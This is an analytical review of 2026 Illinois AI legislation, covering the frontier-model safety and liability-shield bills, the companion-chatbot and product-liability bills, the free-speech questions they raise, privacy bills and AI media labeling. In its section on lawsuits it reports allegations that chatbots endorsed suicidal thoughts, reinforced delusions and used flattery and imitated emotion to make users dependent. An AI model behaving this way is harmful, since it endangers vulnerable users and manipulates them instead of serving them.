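SB 3312, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), resembled SB 3261 without the parts on children, audits and whistleblowers. It used the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same reporting deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours. The bill required large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it every year. The 15-day reports would have gone to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and been exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The agency would instead have given the governor and the legislature an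 anonymized summary each year.

The drafters seem to have worked from California's law and mistakenly left in a reference to that state. One provision let the agency accept compliance with federal reporting rules in place of Illinois's own, and specified that the federal rules need not require reports to the State of California.

SB 3312 also defined incidents more narrowly than SB 3261. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, SB 3261 required the developer to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it. SB 3312 required the developer to report the theft itself only if it resulted in death or bodily injury, by which time a warning would be much less useful.

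The attorney general could seek up to $1 million if a large developer failed to publish or report required information, made misleading statements or broke its own framework. But a company that wrote a weak framework and followed it would not have violated the bill. SB 3261, by contrast, required a developer's plan to be good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out.

The bill also included a plan for ILCompute, a public computing cluster for research, preferably at the University of Illinois. The plan depended on funding from the legislature.

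### SB 3444: protection from lawsuits

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" from its model unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that the model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

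To get this protection, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it until the model's release, and on release publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks. It could skip both if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. It could also redact trade secrets and "proprietary information" without explanation, whereas Edly-Allen's bills required developers to justify redactions.

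Cutinello said SB 3444 would require companies to follow European Union safety rules or make an agreement with a federal agency. In the bill's text, these are alternative ways to qualify for the shield. The bill would treat a developer with a similar protocol of its own as meeting the conditions if it accepted the EU's safety rules for general-purpose AI or agreed to let a federal agency test its models. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), the strictest EU rules start at a tenth of SB 3444's computing-power threshold, so a developer that sells its models in Europe might already have agreed to them.

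A developer could also comply with SB 3444, perhaps most easily, by following another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. If a court accepted California's law as similar enough, a company already obeying it would have received protection in Illinois without doing anything new.

Under SB 3444, a company that published nothing would have faced no penalty beyond going without the shield. Being a frontier developer was therefore an advantage under the bill, rather than a burden as it was under Edly-Allen's bills. The act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers.

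Cunningham filed the bill on February 4, and no other senator ever joined as a co-sponsor, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

| | SB 3261 | SB 3312 | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million; chatbot providers with at least $25 million; a few duties for smaller frontier developers | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million; a few duties for smaller ones | Any frontier developer, including one that spent over $100 million on computing for a model |
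| Main duties | Publish and follow a plan; release no model that poses unreasonable catastrophic risk; hire an auditor every year | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model | None, but a developer must publish a protocol and a report, or use an alternative route, to get the shield |
| Deadlines | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Protocol before release, report at release; no incident reports |
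| Enforcement | Attorney general: up to $1 million per violation, or $50,000 for chatbot providers | Attorney general: up to $1 million per violation | No penalties |
| Liability to victims | Unchanged | Unchanged | None for critical harms, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly |

The threshold of 10^26 operations will miss some dangerous models if developers learn to build equally dangerous ones with less computing power. SB 3261 let the attorney general update the definition by rule. SB 3312 only required the state's technology department to recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting by January 2028. SB 3444 had no procedure for updates, although its alternative test of $100 million in computing costs might have covered some models below the threshold.

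### What the shield would mean for victims

Suppose a man with no scientific training uses a frontier model to make a chemical weapon and releases it in a Chicago train station, killing 20 people and seriously injuring 100. The developer had published its protocol and transparency report and had followed the protocol. But its staff had tested the model's safeguards only in English, and the man asked his questions in another language. A court finds that a reasonable developer would have tested other languages. It also finds that this developer was careless but not reckless, because nobody there knowingly ignored the gap.

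With 120 dead or seriously injured and a chemical weapon, the attack meets the definition of a critical harm. The victims and their families could then bring the following claims:

| Claim | Without SB 3444 | With SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Against the attacker | They would win, but he probably can't pay | The same |
| Against the developer, for negligence | They could recover if they prove that the careless testing caused the harm | They could not recover |
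| Against the developer, for a defective product | They might recover if the court treats the model as a product | They could not recover |
| Against the developer, for recklessness | They would lose on these facts | They would lose on these facts |
| Against another company that built the model into its app | It depends on what that company did | The same, because the shield protects only the developer |

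SB 3444's shield would take away the victims' chance of compensation from a defendant with money. Their case would not be easy even without the shield, because the developer would argue that the attacker's crime, rather than its own testing, caused the deaths.

The threshold would also have let a developer owe less because more people got hurt, which is hard to defend. If the attack had killed or seriously injured 99 people and done less than $1 billion in property damage, the shield would not have applied. At a hypothetical $2 million per victim, the developer could have owed $198 million. With one more victim, it would have owed nothing.

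Edly-Allen's bills would not have limited any of these claims, but they offered victims no compensation. In the example, the 120 claims would total $240 million, 240 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 3261 or SB 3312. Lawsuits would therefore be a greater financial threat to a company than the penalties in either bill.

### The testimony and the response to SB 3444

Wisor's April 9 testimony supported some parts of these bills better than others. The lawsuits over children's suicides are relevant to the child protection half of SB 3261, but they provide little evidence of catastrophic risk, since a single death is far below the threshold in any of the three bills. Cyberattacks are more relevant to that risk, but Cutinello quoted Wisor as saying only that advanced AI had reportedly "enabled" several of them. That falls short of an attack by a model without human oversight,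 and he gave no indication that the damage approached $1 billion.

Wisor's claim about biological weapons, which rested on developers' own safety evaluations, fits the bills best. In the remarks that Cutinello quoted, he didn't name the companies and said only that their models "may" help novices. The claim is still a good argument for mandatory disclosure. If companies' evaluations are the best evidence of the danger, the state has a reason to make every large developer publish a summary of them, as SB 3261 and SB 3312 would have done.

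OpenAI's stated reasons for supporting SB 3444 had little to do with liability. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported approaches like this because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Niedermeyer objected to a "patchwork" of state rules but did not reject state laws altogether. According to Dougherty, she told the subcommittee that Illinois, California and New York could lead with "aligned frameworks" that set a national direction.

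In May, after a month of criticism, Niedermeyer told the Senate in written testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Miller, 2026, *It’s just a bill*). She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward matching state and national standards and had been "silent" on the safe harbor. By then OpenAI had also endorsed SB 315, which became the July act.

This explanation is weak, although it fits the reported statements from April, none of which defends the shield. SB 3444 was OpenAI's own initiative, and the shield was the bill's central provision. The duty to publish existed only as a condition for getting the shield, so without the shield the bill would have required almost nothing of anybody. OpenAI is very unlikely to have overlooked this.

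Cunningham distanced himself from the liability shield sooner. In a mid-April email to Politico, he called it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include "sweeping liability relief for AI developers", according to PPC Land. He may have filed the bill as an opening position for negotiations, as sponsors often do.

Anthropic was the most prominent critic in the industry. Munis reported that Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" is an exaggeration, because the shield would not have covered a family's lawsuit over one death, which falls below the threshold. According to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*, Anthropic was also working behind the scenes to change or kill the bill. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and stood to gain from embarrassing it. But the shield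 would have protected Anthropic too, which makes its opposition more credible than a complaint about a rule that helps only a rival.

Outside the industry, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called SB 3444 a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Miller. Wisor said that 90% of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because an advocacy group commissioned it and the question, as Wisor described it, was about an exemption in general and didn't mention the conditions in SB 3444.

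### Whether a shield is a good idea

The better argument for a shield is that it gives developers certainty. Courts have not settled what reasonable care means for a company that trains frontier models. After a mass killing, a jury would judge the company's testing in hindsight. A developer that can't estimate this risk might hold back a useful model, and an insurer might refuse coverage. With a shield, a company could meet a list of published conditions in advance.

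But SB 3444 would have provided little of this certainty. An Illinois statute can't control claims under the law of other states, and a disaster with hundreds of victims would probably hurt people in several of them. The shield would also have ended if Congress passed an overlapping law, even one with no shield of its own.

The other argument, that the shield would give companies a reason to publish their safety practices, is weak because California and New York had already passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois would have given up a lot in exchange for documents that the companies mostly had to write anyway. The shield's conditions were also easy to meet. For example, the protocol had to state "whether and how" the developer uses outside testers, so a developer could comply by stating that it uses none.

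The critics countered that companies take more care when carelessness costs them money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, told Munis that SB 3444 offered "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law on highly dangerous activities usually disregards the company's state of mind. Companies generally have to pay for harm from such activities even if they were careful, whereas SB 3444 would have excused even careless developers.

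Even with the shield, developers would have some reasons to take care. One whose model helped kill a hundred people would still face public outrage, suits in other states and probably new regulation. But the shield would remove the financial penalty under Illinois law for ordinary negligence. Most serious mistakes are likely to be of that kind, because few companies would knowingly ignore a risk of mass death but many could skip a test when a release is late.

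Liability is limited as an incentive because a company can't pay more than it has. The threat of a $500 billion judgment after a disaster would affect most developers no more than the threat of bankruptcy. Bullock's suggestion deals with this better than a liability shield does. He told Politico that states could require AI companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are, according to PPC Land.

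The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear accidents, offers a precedent. Operators pay into shared insurance pools, and victims don't have to show that anyone was reckless. The pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Weil warned against copying this for AI, because scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents but don't agree to the same extent about AI. In his view, if the government covered the worst AI risks without matching regulation, it would be giving up on reducing them. SB 3444 had an even larger gap, since it would have relieved developers of liability without setting up any fund to pay victims.

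## The bills on chatbots and on liability for harm

Four other bills on the April agenda concerned harm to individuals, such as a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to kill himself, while the frontier bills mainly concerned disasters that kill or injure dozens of people. Edly-Allen's SB 3262 and Ellman's SB 3384 would have regulated how companion chatbots treat their users. Ventura's SB 3502 set out what an injured person would have to prove to win damages from an AI developer. Rezin's SB 3368 included both kinds of provision.

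### What the bills required

SB 3262, the Illinois General Assembly's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act* (2026), would have barred three features from companion products unless an adult user turned them on:

- rewards or praise at unpredictable intervals to keep the user talking, much as a slot machine keeps a gambler playing
- unprompted messages of loneliness, guilt or distress when the user tries to leave or delete the account
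- false statements about what the product is, including a denial that it is a machine

Companies could not offer these features to minors at all. The bill did not require companies to find out who was a minor, but it made no exception for a company that a child had misled, so a cautious company would have had to check ages or drop the features for everyone. Adults would lose little if the features were dropped, since few want a chatbot that makes them feel guilty for logging off.

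Companies would also need a crisis protocol for users who expressed thoughts of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. When the software detected such thoughts, it would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and show a national crisis hotline and a text line. An outside auditor would check compliance every two years, and the company would tell the attorney general each year how many times it had used the protocol.

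Anyone injured by a violation could bring a product defect claim. A user injured because a company broke the rules on notices or crises could recover at least $5,000 per violation, plus legal fees. One clause barred companies from defending themselves with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. A state can't cancel a federal immunity, so this clause would have achieved little if the courts decided that Section 230 covers chatbots.

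Ellman's SB 3384, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act* (2026), was shorter and milder. It required companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a service such as 988, the national crisis line. Companies also had to tell users that they were not talking to a human, at the start and then at least every three hours. These rules were the same for children and adults. Senators later put nearly the same crisis protocol into another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0316*.

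SB 3368, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), went furthest. It barred companies from disclaiming liability if their chatbots gave misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information that led to financial loss or injury. If the harm was financial, the company could avoid liability by correcting the information and making good the loss within 30 days of learning about it. This option did not cover bodily harm, including harm to third parties, such as someone a user attacked. The bill held the company that ran the chatbot responsible and exempted a developer that only licensed the technology. OpenAI would therefore be liable for ChatGPT, but if an airline's booking assistant used an OpenAI model, the airline would be liable instead.

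Rezin's bill added stricter rules for companion chatbots. A company offering one had to use reasonable methods to determine whether a user was a minor and, if so, block access until a parent consented. If a user expressed thoughts of self-harm, the company had to lock the user out for at least 24 hours, or three days for a minor, and show the user how to contact a crisis organization. A company that neglected the rules on minors would be strictly liable if a minor then self-harmed as a result of the chatbot.

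The lockout is the most questionable requirement in the four bills. It would end a dangerous conversation, but it would also cut somebody off just after they had confided that they wanted to die. Users who knew about it might hide such thoughts or open a different chatbot. It would also make false alarms more harmful. A student writing about the deaths in *Romeo and Juliet* can ignore a hotline number on the screen, but a lockout would keep them off the chatbot for three days. Because the company would be liable for cases it missed, it would have a reason to lock out too many people.

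SB 3368 left much of this to the attorney general, who had to write rules on how accurately a company must detect minors and thoughts of self-harm, and on how parents would give consent. Rezin's bill allowed a year between becoming law and taking effect. That might not have been enough time, since the state had already spent more than a year on its rules for AI in hiring.

Ventura's SB 3502, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), defined generative AI as a product but did not make its developers strictly liable for harm. It set no rules for how chatbots should respond. An injured person had to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that it knew or should have known of the danger, and that a practical safer design existed. A company that had tested its system, reduced foreseeable risks and disclosed them could ask the court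 to presume that the product was not defective. If the product was likely to attract users under 17, the company also had to have studied its effect on their development.

Some provisions favored plaintiffs. A court would reduce an injured person's damages by their share of the fault but could never refuse damages entirely for that reason. This matters in suicide cases, where a company may well argue that the user was mostly responsible. The bill also covered harm that occurred before it took effect, if the lawsuit was filed afterwards.

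The bill's poor drafting could have defeated its purpose. It listed careless design, inadequate warnings and a broken warranty as things the plaintiff must prove, and joined them with "and" where "or" was surely meant, so a literal reading would have required a family to prove all three. In a design case, the plaintiff also had to prove that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable unintended uses, which a careful developer would want to prove in its own defense. The bill left other product liability law in place except where the two directly conflicted. But because it allowed liability "only if" the plaintiff proved a lack of reasonable care, a company could have argued that the bill abolished strict liability for AI in Illinois.

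| | SB 3262 (Edly-Allen) | SB 3384 (Ellman) | SB 3368 (Rezin) | SB 3502 (Ventura) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Companion products; any app that remembers a user's past conversations counts as one by default | Companions that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and discuss personal matters | Nearly all chatbots, with extra rules for companions | All generative AI |
| Age checks | Not required, but some features barred for minors | None | Required for companions, with parental consent for minors | Not required, but may help the company's defense |
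| If a user mentions self-harm | Interrupt and show a hotline and a text line | Refer to a crisis service | Companions: lock out for 24 hours, or three days for minors, and show a crisis contact | No rule |
| Notice that it is AI | Constant in text; every 30 minutes in speech | At the start and every three hours | Clear notice in large type | None |
| Who could sue | Injured people and the attorney general | The attorney general only | Injured people | Injured people |
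| Penalties for the state to seek | Up to $5,000 per negligent violation or $10,000 per intentional one | Up to $15,000 a day | None | None |

A fifth bill, Ventura's SB 2995, would have required businesses to tell people when they were dealing with AI by chat, by phone or at a drive-thru, and to let them ask for a human, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

### General assistants

The definitions differ most over general assistants such as ChatGPT. Suppose a 16-year-old uses one for homework and after some months tells it that she wants to die. If the assistant remembers her earlier conversations, SB 3262 presumes that it is a companion product, however the company markets it. SB 3384 probably didn't cover it, because the bill exempted systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance and applied only to software that asks emotional questions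 unprompted. Under SB 3368, coverage would depend on whether the assistant was simulating an "interpersonal relationship", which the bill defined to include professional relationships and even those between strangers.

SB 3262's approach has a drawback, because memory is a common feature. A pharmacy's assistant that remembers a customer's last refill would also count as a companion unless the company could rebut the presumption. But Ellman's exemption is the more serious flaw, since many of the lawsuits that made these bills seem necessary involve ChatGPT.

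### The lawsuits behind the bills

The best-known case concerns Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. According to the complaint, a 14-year-old Florida boy named Setzer killed himself moments after telling a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character that he would "come home right now" (Brittain, 2025). His mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead, and the parties settled in January 2026. Rezin told the subcommittee that several families had settled with companies.

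A larger group of suits concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The suits are about GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, according to Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. The plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

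The motion to coordinate discussed eight of these cases, five of which were over deaths. Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Senators and witnesses talked mostly about children, but three of the five were adults. Age checks and parental consent would not have helped those three, though a crisis protocol that covers every user, as in SB 3262, might have.

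More suits have been filed since the hearings. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the attorneys general of eight more states, not including Illinois, sued on October 14. The eight states accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Four private suits were filed in San Francisco the same day. Tech Justice Law, the group behind them, expected them to join the coordinated cases, which were still pending. One of the four is over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

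Other companies face similar claims. A North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, "coached" their 13-year-old daughter in a suicide plot, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. The case moved to a federal court in California in November.

These suits are good evidence that the problem is serious, but they are poor evidence of how common it is because they contain one side's allegations and come from the conversations that went worst. They can't show how many suicidal users a chatbot sent to a crisis line or talked out of an attempt. Causation is also hard to prove, because some people were already thinking about suicide when they confided in a chatbot. The companies have records that could answer some of these questions. SB 3262 would have required an annual count of crisis interventions, giving the state at least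 one of the missing numbers. The other three bills didn't require any of them.

### Whether existing tort law is enough

The Character.AI case supports Ramakrishnan's view that common-law suits are essential but not enough. Without any new statute, a mother got her claims past a motion to dismiss and obtained a settlement. But the settlement came nearly three years after her son began using the app, and it ended the case before any appeals court ruled. Other companies learned that they might have to pay, but not how to avoid it. A statute like SB 3384 would establish, before anyone died, at least a minimum standard for companies to meet.

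Rezin's complaint was more specific. Schweikert reported that lawmakers at the hearings blamed terms of service for letting companies escape liability for what their chatbots tell people. A Georgia case gives this complaint some support. In May 2025 a judge there ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun rights group. The ABA Journal reported that the journalist had seen warnings that the chatbot's information might be wrong, and these warnings counted in OpenAI's favor.

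However, terms of service are a weaker defense in the cases that most worried the senators. A contract generally doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, and a minor can usually get out of one. Neither rule helps an adult who loses their savings on a chatbot's advice, so Rezin's ban on disclaimers would have mattered most in financial cases. But the bill provided only that a company "may not disclaim liability" for bad information, without specifying when the company would be liable. A court could have read this as making companies pay for any harmful error, or only as removing one defense to claims people could already bring.

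### Whether a chatbot is a product

Abbate, of the Software and Information Industry Association, told the April 9 hearing that a product framework would be harmful because AI constantly evolves and responds to what people type, according to Cutinello. The trade association NetChoice (2026) developed the same argument in a May letter to the House. It contrasted chatbots with brake pads, which stay the same after manufacture and fail in predictable ways. NetChoice said that a chatbot changes with each update, that the same answer can help one person and harm another, and that nobody can predict every failure before release. It concluded that companies should be liable for negligence or fraud but not for harm they took reasonable care to prevent.

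Abbate had a point about SB 3502's wording. The bill's test for a product was what the developer knew when the product "left the developer's control", and ChatGPT never leaves OpenAI's control, because it runs on computers that OpenAI operates or rents. But this hardly shows that developers should owe less, since a chatbot company can change its software for every user at once, while a carmaker that discovers a fault has to recall thousands of cars.

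The argument about unpredictability works only against strict liability. SB 3502 required proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is close to the standard NetChoice itself recommended. Under that bill, a developer would not have been liable for a failure nobody could have foreseen.

Courts have not settled whether chatbots are products subject to strict liability. Character.AI argued that its chatbot was not, because it was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Judge Conway rejected this argument at an early stage. She treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in its design, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions" within it, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

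Her distinction is useful but hard to apply. Failing to check ages is plainly a matter of design, but the case is less clear when a chatbot encourages a boy to kill himself. The defect may lie in its training, yet the harm comes through its words, and the remedy is to change what it writes.

OpenAI is arguing in three federal suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT can't be a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Congress could settle the question nationwide. Dick Durbin, a Democratic U.S. senator from Illinois, and the Republican Josh Hawley have proposed applying product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

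### Whether liability would violate the First Amendment

Abbate also testified that imposing liability for the ideas AI produces "would undoubtedly violate the First Amendment" by restricting the public's right to receive information. Barthold (2026) makes the argument more fully in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*. The Supreme Court has often upheld Americans' right to encounter ideas, and Barthold contends that this right does not depend on where the ideas come from. He adds that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails.

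*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) gives this argument some force. In that case, a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable after two people relied on its mushroom guide and ate poisonous mushrooms. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* draws on that decision to warn that developers facing broad liability would restrict what their models can tell people, starting with some of the information users find most useful. If a chatbot refused every question about drug doses, its owner would face less legal risk, but a parent with a feverish child would lose useful help.

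Still, "undoubtedly" is wrong, because the decisions so far give Abbate's claim only limited support. No court is known to have held that the First Amendment bars a product liability suit over a chatbot's output.

In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights, a partial win for the industry. But she found that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, which powers chatbots) are speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory." *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that her refusal to treat the words as speech reflected the early stage of the case and was not a final holding. An Illinois court would not have to follow her ruling.

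Two defamation cases also bear on the question. The Georgia judge in the Walters case applied ordinary defamation law. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over false accusations of sexual assault that he attributes to its Bard chatbot. She acknowledged "a new frontier for defamation law" but found that ordinary precedents governed the early stages, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). These cases show that a company can face a lawsuit over a chatbot's words, but they don't settle the matter for product liability, because defamation has long been an exception to free speech protection. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* treats chatbot output as protected in general but accepts liability for defamation, incitement and true threats.

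The Florida State suits may produce a more direct answer. The widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. In July 2026 the Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts had given no definitive guidance, and that still seems true in December.

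Abbate's objection applies more strongly to some of the four bills than to others. SB 3384 would let a chatbot discuss anything, as long as the company added a factual notice and a crisis number. Most of SB 3262's bans concern manipulation and deception rather than ideas. SB 3502 is more vulnerable because its definition of design includes a product's "content". SB 3368 is the most vulnerable because it covers "harmful" information as well as false information. If a chatbot correctly explained how a poison works and a user then poisoned someone, the chatbot's owner could be liable, even though the same explanation in a library book would probably be protected.

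### Strict liability and small companies

The House continued the liability debate in May with a hearing on HB 5044, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026). Gong-Gershowitz's bill, barely a page and a half long, would make a chatbot provider liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. It had no exemption for small companies and didn't define injury. Its text came from a model bill by the privacy group EPIC. The bill was already stalled by the time of the hearing, having missed a deadline on March 27 and gone back to the House Rules Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026).

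Ashley Hokenson, a deputy attorney general, supported the bill and said her office had reviewed real examples of harm caused by false information from chatbots, Beecher Local reported. Kahn, of the American Innovators Network, opposed it, arguing that separate state standards could hurt start-ups and favor large technology companies.

Didech replied that every carmaker, from the biggest in Illinois to the smallest, has to install seat belts, and asked why chatbots should be different. Kahn agreed that core safety rules were important but said that strict and broad liability could disproportionately harm small companies.

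They were partly talking about different things. A seat belt rule specifies what a carmaker must do, so a small company can comply and know that it has. HB 5044 had no such specific requirements, and a start-up that had done everything right could still lose a ruinous lawsuit. Didech's comparison therefore supports SB 3384's crisis protocol better than it supports HB 5044. But carmakers also face strict liability for defective cars, and small ones aren't exempt from that either, because the manufacturer's size doesn't make a driver's injuries any less serious.

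Kahn was right that one large judgment would hurt a start-up more than Google, but that is a better reason to adjust the rule than to reject it. SB 3368 required the attorney general to consider a company's size and resources when deciding which safety methods were reasonable. SB 3502 excluded businesses with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users from its definition of a deployer, a company that puts an AI system to use. It had no similar exclusion for small developers. HB 5044 could have made small companies liable only for negligence and kept strict liability for large ones, which can more easily buy insurance and spread the cost among millions of users.

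## The bills on personal data, schools, industries, state agencies and data centers

The other 39 bills on the April agenda covered subjects from doorbell cameras to aquifers. Reporters wrote mostly about chatbots and frontier models, and there seems to be no detailed press account of the Friday session, so the texts and summaries of the bills are the best guide to most of them. The main exception is health care, where Harris (2026), in *Written Testimony*, commented on six bills for the Illinois Health and Hospital Association, which represents more than 200 hospitals.

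### Personal data

Companies that offer chatbots can use people's conversations to train new models. Ventura's SB 3180, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Data Privacy Act*, would have given any company offering AI to Illinois residents a choice of two rules from January 2027:

- The company could not train AI on a user's data and keep the training data indefinitely, unless it first told the user in writing and got written consent.
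- The product had to come with training switched off. The company could train on a user's data only if the user switched it on after a notice that the company would keep the data indefinitely.

The first rule restricts only the combination of training and indefinite storage, so a company could train on everybody's conversations without asking, as long as it eventually deleted its copies. The bill set no time limit, so the company could keep them for ten years. Deleting them also wouldn't remove what a model had already learned from them. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, Ventura's office described SB 3180 as a ban on training by default without clear, separate consent, but only the second rule fits that description. Most companies would presumably have chosen the first.

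Another provision was probably too strict. Whichever rule a company chose, it could not disclose a user's data to a third party without express written consent, and the bill made no exceptions. If a pharmacy offered a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model, for example, each question would go to OpenAI for processing, so the pharmacy would need a customer's written consent before the chatbot could answer.

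Users could sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those were higher. The dollar amounts were the same as under the biometric privacy law. The bill had no exemption for small companies, so one with 20,000 users in Illinois that negligently left out a required notice could have owed $20 million. The bill also left unclear whether a user could recover once or for every violation, a question the legislature had to settle for biometric data in 2024.

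Ventura's SB 3890, the *Illinois Data Privacy Protection Act* (2026), was the broadest privacy bill. It applied to companies that handled the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, not counting data used only to complete a payment. The threshold was 25,000 for companies that made more than a quarter of their revenue from selling personal data. Under the bill, consumers could see the data a company held about them, correct it, get a list of the third parties that had received it, and question the results of profiling, the automated evaluation of, for example, a person's finances, health or behavior.

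Under SB 3890, accepting general terms of use would not have counted as consent, nor would closing a pop-up or clicking a button that a company had designed to mislead. Data brokers would have had to register every January with the attorney general, who would have run a web page where people could delete their information from all registered brokers at once. The page might have been the bill's most useful provision, since few people know which brokers hold their data or have time to write to each one.

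Ventura's office said the bill would let people opt out of profiling in decisions about jobs and housing. The opt-out may not have covered job applicants, because the bill's definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an "employment context", which could include applying for a job.

Harris objected that SB 3890 and two other privacy bills, SB 2875 and SB 2273, duplicated HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. She proposed exempting the hospitals and other organizations that HIPAA covers. The objection is weak against SB 3890 because the bill already excluded patient records and the information that HIPAA protects. Exempting hospitals entirely would have freed them from the bill's rules on other data, such as records of who visits their websites.

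Illinois's Protecting Household Privacy Act limits police access to data from household devices but makes an exception for lawful consent. Ellman's SB 3278 would have extended the act to home security and surveillance systems and tightened the exception, according to LegiPlex's *Illinois 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills*. For example, a doorbell camera company relying on consent to give detectives footage for a burglary investigation would have had to send the owner a written request. The owner would have had to opt in, and the consent would have covered only that investigation.

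SB 3278 also provided that nothing in the act permits a police agency to disclose household data for federal immigration purposes. This is weaker than a ban, because an agency could not cite the act as its authority for handing over the data but might still have been able to do so under some other law.

### Labels on AI-generated media

Edly-Allen's SB 3263, the *Artificial Intelligence Provenance Data Act*, would have required the makers of popular AI tools to label the images, video and audio their tools create. Software could read the label, but people would not necessarily see it. The label had to give, directly or through a link, the company's name, the AI's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier for the item.

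Companies can attach such a label in two main ways. One is to save a short record, called metadata, in the picture's file, much as a phone records when it took a photo. A digital signature on the record makes tampering detectable. The other is to add a watermark, which changes the pixels or the sound in a pattern too faint for people to notice. SB 3263 let companies choose the method but required the label to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technology allowed.

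Metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, and many websites discard metadata when they compress an upload. A watermark is more likely to survive both, but heavy editing can destroy it, and a skilled person can often remove it.

The bill therefore gave duties to several kinds of company:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Makers of AI tools with over 1 million monthly users | Label the content; offer the public a free tool that reads the labels |
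| Social media, messaging services, search engines and browsers with over 2 million monthly users | Look for labels that follow common standards; show users that a label exists; not knowingly strip it |
| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | On new devices, label recordings by default and let users opt out |
| Companies that license an AI tool from its maker | Keep the labeling function, or lose the license within 96 hours of the maker learning that it is gone |
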